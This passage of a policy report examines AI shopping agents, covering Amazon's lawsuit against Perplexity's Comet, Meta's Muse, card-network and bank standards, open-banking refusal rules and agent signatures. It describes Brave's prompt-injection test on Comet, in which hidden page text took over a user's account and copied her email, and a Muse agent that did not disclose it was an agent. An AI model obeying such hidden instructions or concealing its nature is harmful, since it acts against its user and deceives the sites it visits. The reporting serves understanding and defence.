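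On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. She had indicated at an earlier hearing that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon had also easily passed the $5,000 threshold, because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* reports that she also told Perplexity to delete the Amazon data it had collected.

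Her decision followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page, and it kept using Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power liable. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) takes the case to mean that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have voluntarily shared their passwords.

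The injunction never took effect, because the appeals court suspended it while Perplexity appealed. *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon defended the injunction in April by calling Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law. At the June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old computer fraud law to AI.

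### Why the court held that the user "accesses" Amazon

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* on 4 August. Smith's reasoning for the three judges (2026) depends on the route information takes between the user, Perplexity and Amazon.

Suppose the user asks the Assistant to find running shoes on Amazon. The browser on her laptop requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where an AI system works out the next step. The servers send back an instruction, such as clicking on a particular pair. The browser clicks, and Amazon receives a request from her laptop.

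Perplexity's servers therefore receive pictures of pages that Amazon has already sent to the user, and never contact Amazon's servers themselves. McSherry and colleagues add that the user's password stays on her device, as does the login cookie, a short piece of text that lets Amazon recognise her browser and keep her logged in.

The judges then turned to the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. That means a person or a company, and Smith concluded that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". So either the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had said that access means entering a computer system. The user's laptop had entered Amazon's system and Perplexity's servers had not, so the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

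Earlier cases did not settle the matter. In *Power Ventures*, the court assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had permission. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a lower court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that copied what Facebook showed its users. But the Assistant does more than that extension, which only collected data passively.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The CFAA carries criminal penalties and also allows civil suits. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the court feared Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

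The California statute looks harder for Perplexity to overcome, because it also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed. Perplexity's servers choose the next click, which seems a lot like causing access. The court still held that the user was the relevant person, for the same reason as under the federal law. That holding is probably the least convincing part of the decision.

Amazon had also failed to show that it needed urgent protection. It had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court found this evidence weak and abstract, and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice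 and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The court decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon, so it did not have to decide whether Perplexity had permission. Perplexity and Amazon disagree about whether a user's permission outweighs a platform's refusal, and the court did not rule on that.

### What Amazon can still do

The August ruling weakens one legal means of keeping agents out, but it does not give Perplexity or Comet users a right to enter Amazon's store. A right like that would have to come from elsewhere, such as the open-banking rules that give customers some control over their account data.

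Amazon can still block agents by technical means, and it blocked Muse less than seven weeks after the ruling. It can also enforce its terms of service, as the judges noted in a footnote. Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail, and Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ under the CFAA in 2022, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

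However, Amazon's terms mainly bind its shoppers, so a user who sends an agent there is the one who breaks the rules. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Amazon seems unlikely to sue its own customers over a shoe purchase, but it could close their accounts. The tool argument lets the user choose the agent but also makes her responsible for that choice.

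The court also left open whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, which covers harms outside a contract. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote.

Agents with a different design might also fall outside the ruling. Cooley notes that a company could still be liable if it controlled its agent more closely, or if its own servers communicated with the website. Several products already differ from Comet in this way:

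| Product | Whose computer contacts the platform | Outcome under the CFAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power Ventures' website | Power's | Power liable |
| BrandTotal's browser extension | The user's | BrandTotal not liable |
| Comet's Assistant, as the August ruling describes it | The user's, on instructions from Perplexity | Amazon unlikely to win |
| Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" | Probably Perplexity's, using its own Amazon accounts | No ruling |
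| Meta's Muse | A virtual machine on a server | No ruling |

Muse may be in a weaker position than Comet, because its requests to Amazon come from the virtual machine and not from the user's laptop. Meta could reply that the virtual machine is effectively the user's. The *Cablevision* case, which Goldman also discusses, would give that reply some support. In that case, a company recorded television programmes for its customers on its own equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button.

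Where an agent's browser runs is a poor guide to whether the agent is safe. Comet and Muse can make the same mistake when ordering the same shoes. Comet may put more at risk, because it can work inside the browser where the user is already logged in to her email. The distinction makes sense in a law about breaking into computers, but it is little help to a shop or customer choosing which agents to trust.

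### The amended complaint

In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" in its petition (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, saying that evidence from the servers contradicted what Perplexity had told the judges.

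Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about work by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. A claim like that would avoid the tool argument, because Perplexity could hardly say that a customer had acted if its own staff went into Amazon's store to work on the Assistant.

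The judge then removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December. Amazon's accusation about the servers may explain why. The August ruling relied on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so it would not protect the mobile version of Comet if that version uses Perplexity's servers to fetch Amazon's pages.

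That explanation is a guess, and the December decision is a modest win for Amazon either way. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether they could support a claim, so Amazon still has to prove them.

### What the user cannot see

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs it to do. Prompt injection is a problem for this claim, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction is carrying out somebody else's intent with the user's account.

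Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated this on Comet. Educated Guesswork describes their test, in which a user asked only for a summary of a Reddit page. Hidden instructions on the page let the attacker take over her Perplexity account and copy email from her Gmail. A person reading the same page would have been in no danger.

On a marketplace like Amazon, a dishonest seller could hide the instruction in a product photo, where a shopper would see only visual noise. If the agent then bought that seller's shoes, the user would probably think it had made an odd choice.

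Educated Guesswork nonetheless doubts that this justifies Amazon's lawsuit. Every browser has security flaws, some just as dangerous, and Amazon doesn't sue browser makers. Ordinary card fraud is probably an easier way to rob Amazon's customers. Amazon could also look for hidden instructions itself, at least in the listings on its site.

These are good replies to Amazon, but they don't show that the user is a good judge of agents. She can tell whether an agent is convenient and whether it bought the right shoes last time, but she would need to be a security researcher to find out how well it resists hidden instructions. So in practice, letting the user decide often means that she picks a provider and the provider decides what is safe.

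Users may not know what their agent sends to its provider. On 27 November 2026, two Californians filed a proposed class action over Comet's privacy settings. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports their claim that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off its access to their browsing history and when they had not opened the Assistant. The court has not ruled, and no independent investigation has confirmed the claim.

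If it is true, it would also embarrass McSherry and colleagues, who support Perplexity and told the Ninth Circuit that its servers receive nothing about a page unless the user asks the Assistant to act on it. They had lawyers and technical experts, and the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox, had joined their brief. An ordinary customer is much less likely to work out what the software does.

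### Harm to people who did not consent

A user can accept risks to her own money, but she can't accept risks on behalf of other shoppers. The Verge's reporters had agreed to use Muse when they had it hold items in carts at The RealReal for hours, but the people who wanted to buy those items hadn't agreed to that.

Goldman recalls a similar case from 2007, in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether the August ruling implies that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether the older case implies that Amazon should beat Perplexity on other grounds.

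The cases seem compatible if a toolmaker's responsibility grows with its part in the harm. A company that helps thousands of people get round a limit on scarce goods does more than supply a tool. Perplexity's critics can reasonably point to the August 2025 update that got past Amazon's barrier. But Amazon's lawsuit also covers purchases such as one pair of shoes for one customer, which don't deprive other shoppers the way a ticket broker's purchases do.

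Supporters of user choice can also reply that a platform doesn't need to judge agents to prevent this kind of harm. The RealReal could limit how often anyone may put the same item back in a cart, with or without an agent. This approach works for hoarding because a shop can define and count it, but it works less well for a bank that can't tell an agent from a thief.

### Permissions a user can take back

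A user who can't inspect an agent could still limit the damage it might do by giving it little power at first and withdrawing that power if something goes wrong. She might let it search for shoes for a month before she lets it buy any. People treat a new human assistant in much the same way.

Comet's design makes it difficult for a user to set detailed permissions that a shop will enforce. The agent works inside her logged-in browser, so it is, as Educated Guesswork puts it, "basically the user". She can switch the Assistant off altogether, but she can't tell Amazon to accept its searches and refuse its orders, because Amazon sees both as coming from her. She needs the shop's help to get this kind of control, because the agent must have a separate identity, as in Walmart's planned Agent Profiles, where the customer sets a spending limit.

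Withdrawing permission also comes too late once an attacker has copied her email.

The provider can add protections without asking the platform. It can keep the shopping session apart from the user's email, so that a page on Reddit can't reach her Gmail. Educated Guesswork describes this as possible, at least in theory. An attack in Amazon's own listings is much harder to stop, because the agent has to read the listings to do its job. Filters that look for hidden instructions might catch some attacks, but research on them has not been encouraging.

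A provider could also put a spending cap in ordinary code that runs outside the AI model. Hidden text might lead the model to try to buy a $900 watch, but the code would block the order. This is much more reliable than telling the model to be careful. However, the cap would not stop a bad purchase below the limit, such as $149 for worthless shoes.

Providers know more than anyone else about how their agents fail, so it makes sense to rely on them for much of this judgment. But they also want people to use their agents, and they don't always accept the risk. In its cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming any responsibility for data security. Amazon was not a neutral reader of those terms. Still, if a provider wants platforms to trust its safeguards, it should be willing to pay for the losses when they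 fail.

Users would still have the right to choose a tool like Comet if it identified itself on every visit. But no ruling so far requires Amazon to admit an agent that identifies itself honestly.

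## The case for a common standard set by networks or by law

Supporters of a common standard think neither side of a transaction should write the test it applies to the other. Amazon and Perplexity each prefer their own test. A test that Amazon wrote might fail any agent that skips sponsored products, and one that Perplexity wrote would presumably pass its own agent, Comet. If someone else set the conditions, an agent that met them could shop even if it cost the platform some advertising revenue, and an agent that failed them would be kept out even if its users liked it.

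A common standard would also save work. If 20 agent providers want to buy from 1,000 shops and every shop judges every provider, the shops have to make 20,000 judgements. With a common standard, each provider would be assessed once and each shop would only have to look up the result. Small shops would gain the most, because few of them employ anyone who could test an agent for prompt injection.

Supporters disagree about who should write the standard. Some would leave it to card networks and industry groups, which already have contracts with most shops and banks. Others want a law that limits the reasons for which a company may refuse an agent.

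### What Visa and Mastercard require

A shop in Lisbon accepts a card from a bank in Ohio because both have agreed to the same network's rules. Visa and Mastercard are now extending this arrangement to AI agents.

Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce* reports that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent and gives it a unique identity before letting it transact on its network. A registered agent pays with a token, which stands in for the card number. According to Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce*, the agent must also stay within the permissions and limits the consumer set.

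Retailers need a way to recognise these agents, so in October 2025 Mastercard launched its Agent Pay Acceptance Framework. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* describes a version for retailers with few technical staff. The company that delivers the retailer's web pages checks each agent's signature, admits agents that Mastercard has approved, and blocks "untrusted traffic". An approved agent then enters its token in the card fields of the ordinary checkout form. A retailer that adopts this setup chooses to screen agents but relies on Mastercard's judgment of each one.

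Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol the same month, also to help merchants tell agents from malicious bots. Visa wrote it with Cloudflare. Visa wants merchants to recognise good agents so that they don't block legitimate purchases by mistake, according to Digital Transactions' *Visa Launches Trusted Agent, an Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Visa released a wider framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026).

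A legal alert on Mondaq sets out what Visa requires of a company that lets users pay through agents:

- It must register with Visa.
- It must verify and authenticate the user's instruction.
- It must enforce limits that match what the user delegated.
- It must keep records of the instruction and the transaction.

Visa has tested linking agent payments to users' instructions in a programme called Agentic Ready. In July 2026 it said that users in the programme authenticated agent payments with a passkey, a login key stored on the user's device, and that this tied each payment to "their explicit instruction".

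These duties deal reasonably well with impostors, missing authority and overspending, but they do much less about prompt injection. They also can't stop hoarding like that at The RealReal, because an unpaid cart never reaches the card network.

Visa and Mastercard enforce their own rules by contract. Mastercard can keep an unregistered agent off its network, and the Mondaq alert mentions fines and other charges for companies that break the networks' rules. It is unclear whether a rejected agent provider can appeal, though it could try another network. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, a payments company from Singapore, have proposed shared principles for identifying and admitting agents, but Electronic Payments International notes that each would keep its own verification and decision-making. A provider that Visa approves may therefore have to qualify again with another network.

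The networks' rules also leave out many agents. Visa can't tell an agent that types an ordinary card number into a checkout form from any other shopper. Even when a shop can recognise an approved agent, it may still turn it away. Under the networks' long-standing card rules, a shop that accepts Visa cards can't reject one because of which bank issued it. The networks could write a similar rule for agents, which would make registration much more valuable, but none seems to exist yet, and Amazon would probably fight it.

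### The principles six banks published

On 22 September 2026, two days after Amazon began blocking Muse, six banks published the paper *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The banks were Bank of America and Capital One from the United States, NatWest from Britain, ING from the Netherlands, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and ASB Bank from New Zealand. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* lists the paper's five areas as transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability.

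The first principle is that everyone involved should know when an agent "is helping to make or facilitate a transaction", and for whom it acts. Loosemore (2026), in *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, calls this the "crunchiest question" in the paper and describes a small test of it. He runs a website that gives bin collection dates in the UK, and he has built two interfaces that software can use directly. When a friend asked Muse for a collection date, Muse used the website as a person would and did not disclose that it was an agent. This was one trial with nothing at stake, but the result is consistent with what Amazon said about Muse and what Meta told its users.

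The banks describe some dangers that the disputes over Amazon have mostly left out. Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026) mentions agents that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), the banks also warn that an agent might favour a product because the agent's provider earns a higher commission on it, or because recommending it takes less computing. The user would get a worse product even though the agent had obeyed every instruction and nobody had attacked it.

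The banks want each purchase to carry an auditable record for use in disputes. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) says the record would cover what the customer asked for, what authority she gave, and what happened before and after payment.

Banks have a commercial reason to want customers to trust agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) cites research in which half of Americans said they had made a retail purchase with help from AI, but only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. A trusted standard could bring more business to banks, shops and agent providers.

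InfoCom describes the principles as voluntary and non-binding, with no timetable. No one enforces them, so a rejected agent provider has no decision to appeal. The six banks wrote the paper, and no agent provider, shop or consumer group co-signed it. The banks have invited other companies to contribute, and they plan a second paper on putting the principles into practice. They also intend to discuss their proposals with policymakers, who could make some of the principles binding.

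The section on choice is the most relevant to refusals. InfoCom reports that the banks count restrictions on agents' access to platforms as a risk, along with compulsory digital wallets and higher charges for alternative providers. But the banks also accept that a provider may choose which services to support, on grounds of security, legal requirements or commercial viability. With that exception, the principle rules out very little, because a bank that refused agents for fear of losing deposits could say that admitting them was not commercially viable, and a shop could say the same about lost advertising.

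Bank of America signed the paper in September, and by mid-October it was stopping agents from moving money out of consumer deposits. This does not break the paper's principles, because they cover only payments from consumers to merchants. They don't cover transfers to a savings account at another bank, which are the transfers banks have the strongest commercial reason to block.

### What open banking says about refusal

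Banks had the same argument with budgeting apps and payment services over shared passwords in the 2010s. The EU addressed it in its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, and other countries followed with their own "open banking" rules.

PSD2 gives each party a different part of the decision. A company that wants to start payments from other people's bank accounts needs a licence from a national regulator, along with insurance or a similar guarantee. It must identify itself to the bank each time it starts a payment. The customer consents to the payment, and the bank cannot require the company to sign a contract with it first.

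Under Article 68, the bank may then refuse access for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" that relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access by that particular company. It normally has to tell the customer why, and it must report the incident at once to the regulator, which assesses the case and can intervene. A rejected company therefore has an authority to complain to. The six banks' principles do not provide one, and the card networks' rules do not appear to either.

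In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) set a looser test than Europe's in a rule implementing section 1033 of a 2010 law. The rule allows a bank to refuse an outside company on risk-management grounds if the refusal relates to a "specific risk of which the data provider is aware" and the bank applies it in a "consistent and non-discriminatory manner". The rule gives poor data security as an example. The bank must also record its reason and give it to the company. Unlike a European bank, an American bank would not have to connect the company to unauthorised or fraudulent access.

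The American rule gives an agent less than PSD2 does, though, because it mainly covers data, such as balances and past transactions, while PSD2 also covers payments. Under the American rule, a bank would have to hand over account details that the company could use to start a payment elsewhere, but it would not have to carry out a transfer on the company's instructions.

In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to replace much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the regulation kept essentially the same ground for refusal. It added a list of obstacles that banks may not put in a company's way, and a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the permissions they have given. Until the new regulation applies, the national laws based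 on Article 68 of PSD2 continue to govern refusals.

The American rule is not being enforced. According to National Law Review, bank trade groups sued on the day the CFPB issued it, and a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing it. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. In August the CFPB sent a proposed revision to the White House office that reviews regulations, but the agency had not published a final version when the banks made their refusals in October.

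Two of the points the CFPB is reconsidering matter a great deal for agents. The first is who counts as a consumer's authorised representative. If an agent provider counts, it could request the consumer's data by right. The second is whether banks may charge for access, which the 2024 rule prohibited. A charge that reflects the cost of answering requests seems fair, but a bank that charged $50 a month per customer would keep most agents out without formally refusing any.

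### A bank's refusal under each test

Suppose a user asks her agent to move $400 from her checking account to a savings account elsewhere, and her bank refuses. Visa's and Mastercard's rules for agents probably don't help her, because they cover card payments and this is a bank transfer. The other tests give different results depending on the bank's reason:

| The bank's reason | Six banks' principles | EU, Article 68 | US rule of 2024 (not enforced) |
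| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent signs in as the customer | Acceptable | Acceptable, since a licensed company must identify itself | Acceptable, since outside companies must use a separate interface |
| The provider can't show that it keeps data secure | Acceptable | Mostly a matter for the regulator that licenses the provider | Acceptable |
| The provider's agent has already made unauthorised payments | Acceptable | Acceptable, with evidence and a report to the regulator | Acceptable |
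| Agents in general can fall for hidden instructions | Acceptable | Probably not enough | Doubtful, unless the bank knows of a weakness in this agent |
| Customers might move their deposits elsewhere | Arguably acceptable | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

The principles cover a purchase better than this transfer, so their column shows how a bank could apply the same reasoning. The entries are all interpretations of general wording, which a court or regulator might read differently.

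JPMorgan's objection to shared passwords holds up throughout. Open banking exists partly to end password sharing, so it gives little support to an agent that works as Muse did at launch. According to National Law Review, the line the banks drew in October closely follows the design of the section 1033 rule.

A ban on all transfers by agents would do worse in Europe. If Meta obtained a licence to start payments, or worked through a company that had one, a European bank could not turn Muse away merely for being an agent, and would need evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access by the licensed company. Muse still could not spend freely, because EU law generally requires the customer to authenticate an online payment and ties her approval to the amount and the recipient. She would probably approve the $400 transfer on her phone. European open banking is therefore a good precedent for an agent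 that prepares a payment for its user to approve, but a much weaker one for an agent that pays when its user is not there to approve.

Article 68 is hardest to apply to prompt injection. Brave's test on Comet, for example, does not show that another company's agent has made an unauthorised payment, so a bank that took the wording literally might have to wait until customers lost money. The American wording suits agents better here, because a bank could refuse a specific agent after a researcher had demonstrated the flaw and before a thief used it. Alternatively, European regulators could test for such flaws when they license a provider.

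The argument for open banking also doesn't extend to shops. It rests on the idea that the money and account records are in some sense the customer's, even while the bank holds them. A shop holds nothing of the customer's until she places an order, so a law that made Amazon admit her agent would need another justification, and the best one is probably promoting competition.

### Why India paused its protocol

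India is trying to build a single national standard for agents that make payments. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which banks own and the central bank oversees, runs the instant-payment system UPI. Currently, only users and authorised payment apps can start a UPI payment. Raj explains in *Will AI be making UPI payments for you now?* that an agent can find a flight from Mumbai to Delhi but has to stop when it is time to pay.

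NPCI's Unified Agentic Protocol would check that an agent is registered, that the user authorised it, and that the payment falls within the user's limits. Banks, apps and shops could then accept the same agents without negotiating separately with each other (Kawale, 2026, *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol*). The protocol would probably build on Reserve Pay, which lets customers set money aside for later payments (Apetrei, 2026, *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*). Banks currently cap the amount set aside at about $105, for up to 90 days.

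NPCI had planned to launch the protocol at a conference in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, but late the evening before, it told the industry that the launch was off. *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (Kawale, 2026) cites five people aware of the decision, who said that NPCI was awaiting regulatory clearance. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, must approve the protocol before it can start. The remaining work concerned user protection, liability when agents "go rogue", and rules governing the technology. One of the five said that existing guidelines assume a human user and that the industry needs "enforceable guidelines" for agents. They expected NPCI to seek approval again within months.

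NPCI did not comment, and all the sources were anonymous, so it is hard to say which concern mattered most to the central bank. The design has a gap that might worry a regulator. One person told Kawale in July that the protocol should ensure that agents follow their instructions, but another said NPCI would not see what an agent buys. If so, NPCI could block a payment of 2,000 rupees against a limit of 500, but someone else would have to check whether the agent had bought rice or running shoes.

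With the pause, a public authority stopped a standard before anyone could lose money under it, which is an advantage of involving the state. But the pause also leaves the market to companies that are ready sooner. Kawale reports that the Indian payments company Pine Labs has already released its own agent protocol.

### Whose consent other authorities require

Under PSD2 a licensed company needs the customer's consent but not the bank's, and Britain kept nearly the same rule after it left the EU. Neither rule was written with AI agents in mind, and British institutions are still working out how theirs applies to agents. UK Finance (2025), a trade body for banks and payment companies, told a forum of British regulators that it was unclear how existing principles apply to agents, particularly on liability.

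*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, asks whether a central body should require agents to have an identity. It compares this to the identity checks that banks carry out on new customers. Under that model, a public authority sets the principle and private companies do the checking. The blog does not represent the Bank's official policy.

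A Chinese court has given platforms more power over access. In a 2016 case between the social network Sina Weibo and the networking app Maimai, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that an app taking user data through a platform's interface needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. The case was about personal data and a rival app, and it is not a regulator's position on agents. But similar reasoning could allow a Chinese shopping site to refuse an agent sent by one of its customers.

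In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. It advises them to limit what an agent can reach and to have people approve significant actions. This helps a company build a safer agent, but it does not settle whether a platform has to let that agent in.

### Objections to private rules

Companies that write a standard can write it to suit themselves. Visa and Mastercard earn money when people pay by card, and an agent that always looked for the cheapest way to pay might choose a bank transfer instead. EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance* describes Visa's protocol as an attempt to keep cards central to online shopping. The Banking Scene says of the software that chooses how to pay, "Whoever controls that layer increasingly controls commerce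 itself." Payment companies that don't want others to control that software have a motive to write rules that keep agents dependent on them.

Registration also favours big providers. Meta can hire people to deal with Visa's requirements, but a two-person company may struggle. An agent like OpenClaw, which people can run on their own computers, may have no company behind it that could promise to obey the rules and pay the fines. Such an agent could be unable to register even if it is safe.

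A private company can sometimes set a standard by choosing a default. According to Business Standard, Cloudflare's default settings for new websites have blocked agents from pages with advertisements since 15 September 2026. Owners can change this, but many people never change a default. The rule seems better suited to protecting advertising revenue than shoppers, because whether a page carries advertising is a poor guide to whether an agent is dangerous there.

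Consumers have had little part in this. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, held a forum with companies building these systems. Its *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* records that Visa and Skyfire, another company in this field, acknowledged that websites may start charging agents small fees for access. The fees could help pay for good information online, but they could also make unbiased product data harder to afford.

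Supporters of private rules can reply that a card network's bias is less harmful than Amazon's. Visa profits from a completed purchase at almost any shop, so it has little reason to reject a safe agent that takes customers from one shop to another. It is more likely to admit too many agents than too few. This reply is fair for card purchases, but it doesn't cover agents that pay by bank transfer.

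The law could also regulate how companies write standards without setting the standards itself. The CFPB did this for open banking in 2024. An industry body that wanted the agency's recognition had to be open to all interested parties, balance their influence, and give them due process and a way to appeal. In January 2025 the agency recognised one such body, the Financial Data Exchange. The six banks' September paper, which no agent provider signed, would not have met these conditions, and neither would rules that a network writes alone.

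### Objections to public rules

Public rules tend to arrive late. The European Commission proposed PSD2 in 2013, and the technical standards that made it work took full effect in 2019. Congress passed section 1033 in 2010, the CFPB took 14 years to write a rule, and a court then blocked it. By contrast, Amazon and JPMorgan both turned Muse away within about five weeks of its launch.

Some in the industry would prefer to wait. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, identified possible gaps in the law on agent payments in a published paper but did not call for immediate new regulation. A rule written now for the agents of 2026 could easily fit later ones badly.

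But private rules can also come late. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that the six banks published their principles when payment companies were already moving ahead with the technology. American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table* warns that the industry is building ways for agents to pay faster than ways to verify who they are. It compares this to the early years of online shopping, when card companies allowed payments without a physical card before they had good defences against fraud. The resulting fraud cost billions and took years to contain.

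A legal right of access can also work poorly in practice. Some European banks complied with PSD2 but made outside services awkward to use, for example by making customers authenticate more often than necessary. In 2020 the European Banking Authority published an opinion on which of these obstacles were unlawful. A bank required to admit agents could similarly send the user so many confirmation requests that she gives up and makes the transfer herself.

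A law on refusals does not have to describe the technology, which is the best reply to the complaint about lateness. The EU wrote Article 68 long before AI agents made purchases, and most of it still applies without much difficulty. Legislators would mainly need to decide whether an agent provider can get a licence, and how to treat a user who wants to approve a budget once instead of approving every payment.

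They could also start with a much smaller rule, requiring a company that refuses an agent to tell the agent's provider why. This would not have forced Amazon to admit Muse, and Amazon gave its reasons publicly anyway. The rule would matter more to a small provider whose agent stops working at a bank when no journalist is asking the bank for an explanation.

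## Checking an agent once, when it registers

A shop, a card network or a government office could judge an AI agent and its provider once, before the agent buys anything, and record the result. After that, a shop would only need to confirm that the agent visiting it is the one on record. Card networks already register agents that pay with their cards, and several groups want similar registration for agents' other online activities.

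Checking an agent at registration is appealing partly because shops can share one assessment, as they would under any common standard. The user doesn't have to do anything, because the check happens before she asks for her shoes.

Registration also identifies a company that is answerable for the agent. If a registered agent places an order with a stolen card, the shop can complain to that company or sue it, whereas with an unregistered agent the shop would have little more than an internet address. A company that expects complaints will probably take more care. Number plates similarly help the police find the owner of a speeding car, though they don't stop anyone from speeding.

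A register can also help other shops act on what one shop learns. Suppose a shop discovers that an agent is sending customers' addresses to a stranger. The shop can block the agent from its own site, but the agent will keep doing this on thousands of others. If those shops all checked the same register, removing the agent from it would protect their customers too.

Checking agents at registration works only if a shop can match a visitor to a registration record, and most shops are far from being able to do that. PYMNTS found that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI traffic.

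### How a signed request proves who sent it

The main attempt to fix this is Web Bot Auth, which lets a website check which company an automated visitor comes from. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted it as a working draft on 1 September 2026, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

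The agent provider first creates a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website. When its agent asks a shop for a page, the provider's software uses the private key to compute a signature for that request. The request carries three extra lines: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and a pointer to the provider's published keys.

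The shop, or the security company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and tests the signature. If the signature matches the key, whoever holds the private key sent the request. Any program can use the name Muse, but it can't produce a matching signature without Meta's private key.

Checking the signature guards well against impostors but does little else. The shop learns that Meta's software sent the request, but not which user wanted the shoes or whether anyone did. A thief who copied Meta's private key would pass the check. So would a criminal who published his own keys and signed every request correctly, because a valid signature shows only who is visiting.

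A shop therefore also needs a list of providers that it has some reason to trust. In October 2025 Cloudflare published a format for such lists, which lets a site get the locations of many providers' keys from one curated list instead of finding each one separately. If shops admit only the agents on a list, whoever curates it is in effect running a register.

Meta seems to have started signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026, about three weeks after Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself. Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, which detects bots for websites, reported the signatures in a LinkedIn post. He had seen only "a relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta. He gave no count or percentage, and he didn't distinguish Muse from a Meta search crawler that also signs its requests. Rijo notes that Meta had not announced the change and that its public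 documentation did not mention it at the end of October.

Segura concluded that websites still need other ways to detect agents. DataDome sells such tools, but his conclusion follows from what he saw. As long as Meta signs only some requests, a shop can accept a signed one but can't assume that an unsigned one is fake. If Meta signed them all, a shop could reject any program that identified itself as Muse without a valid signature.

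### A visit under the Personal Agent Protocol

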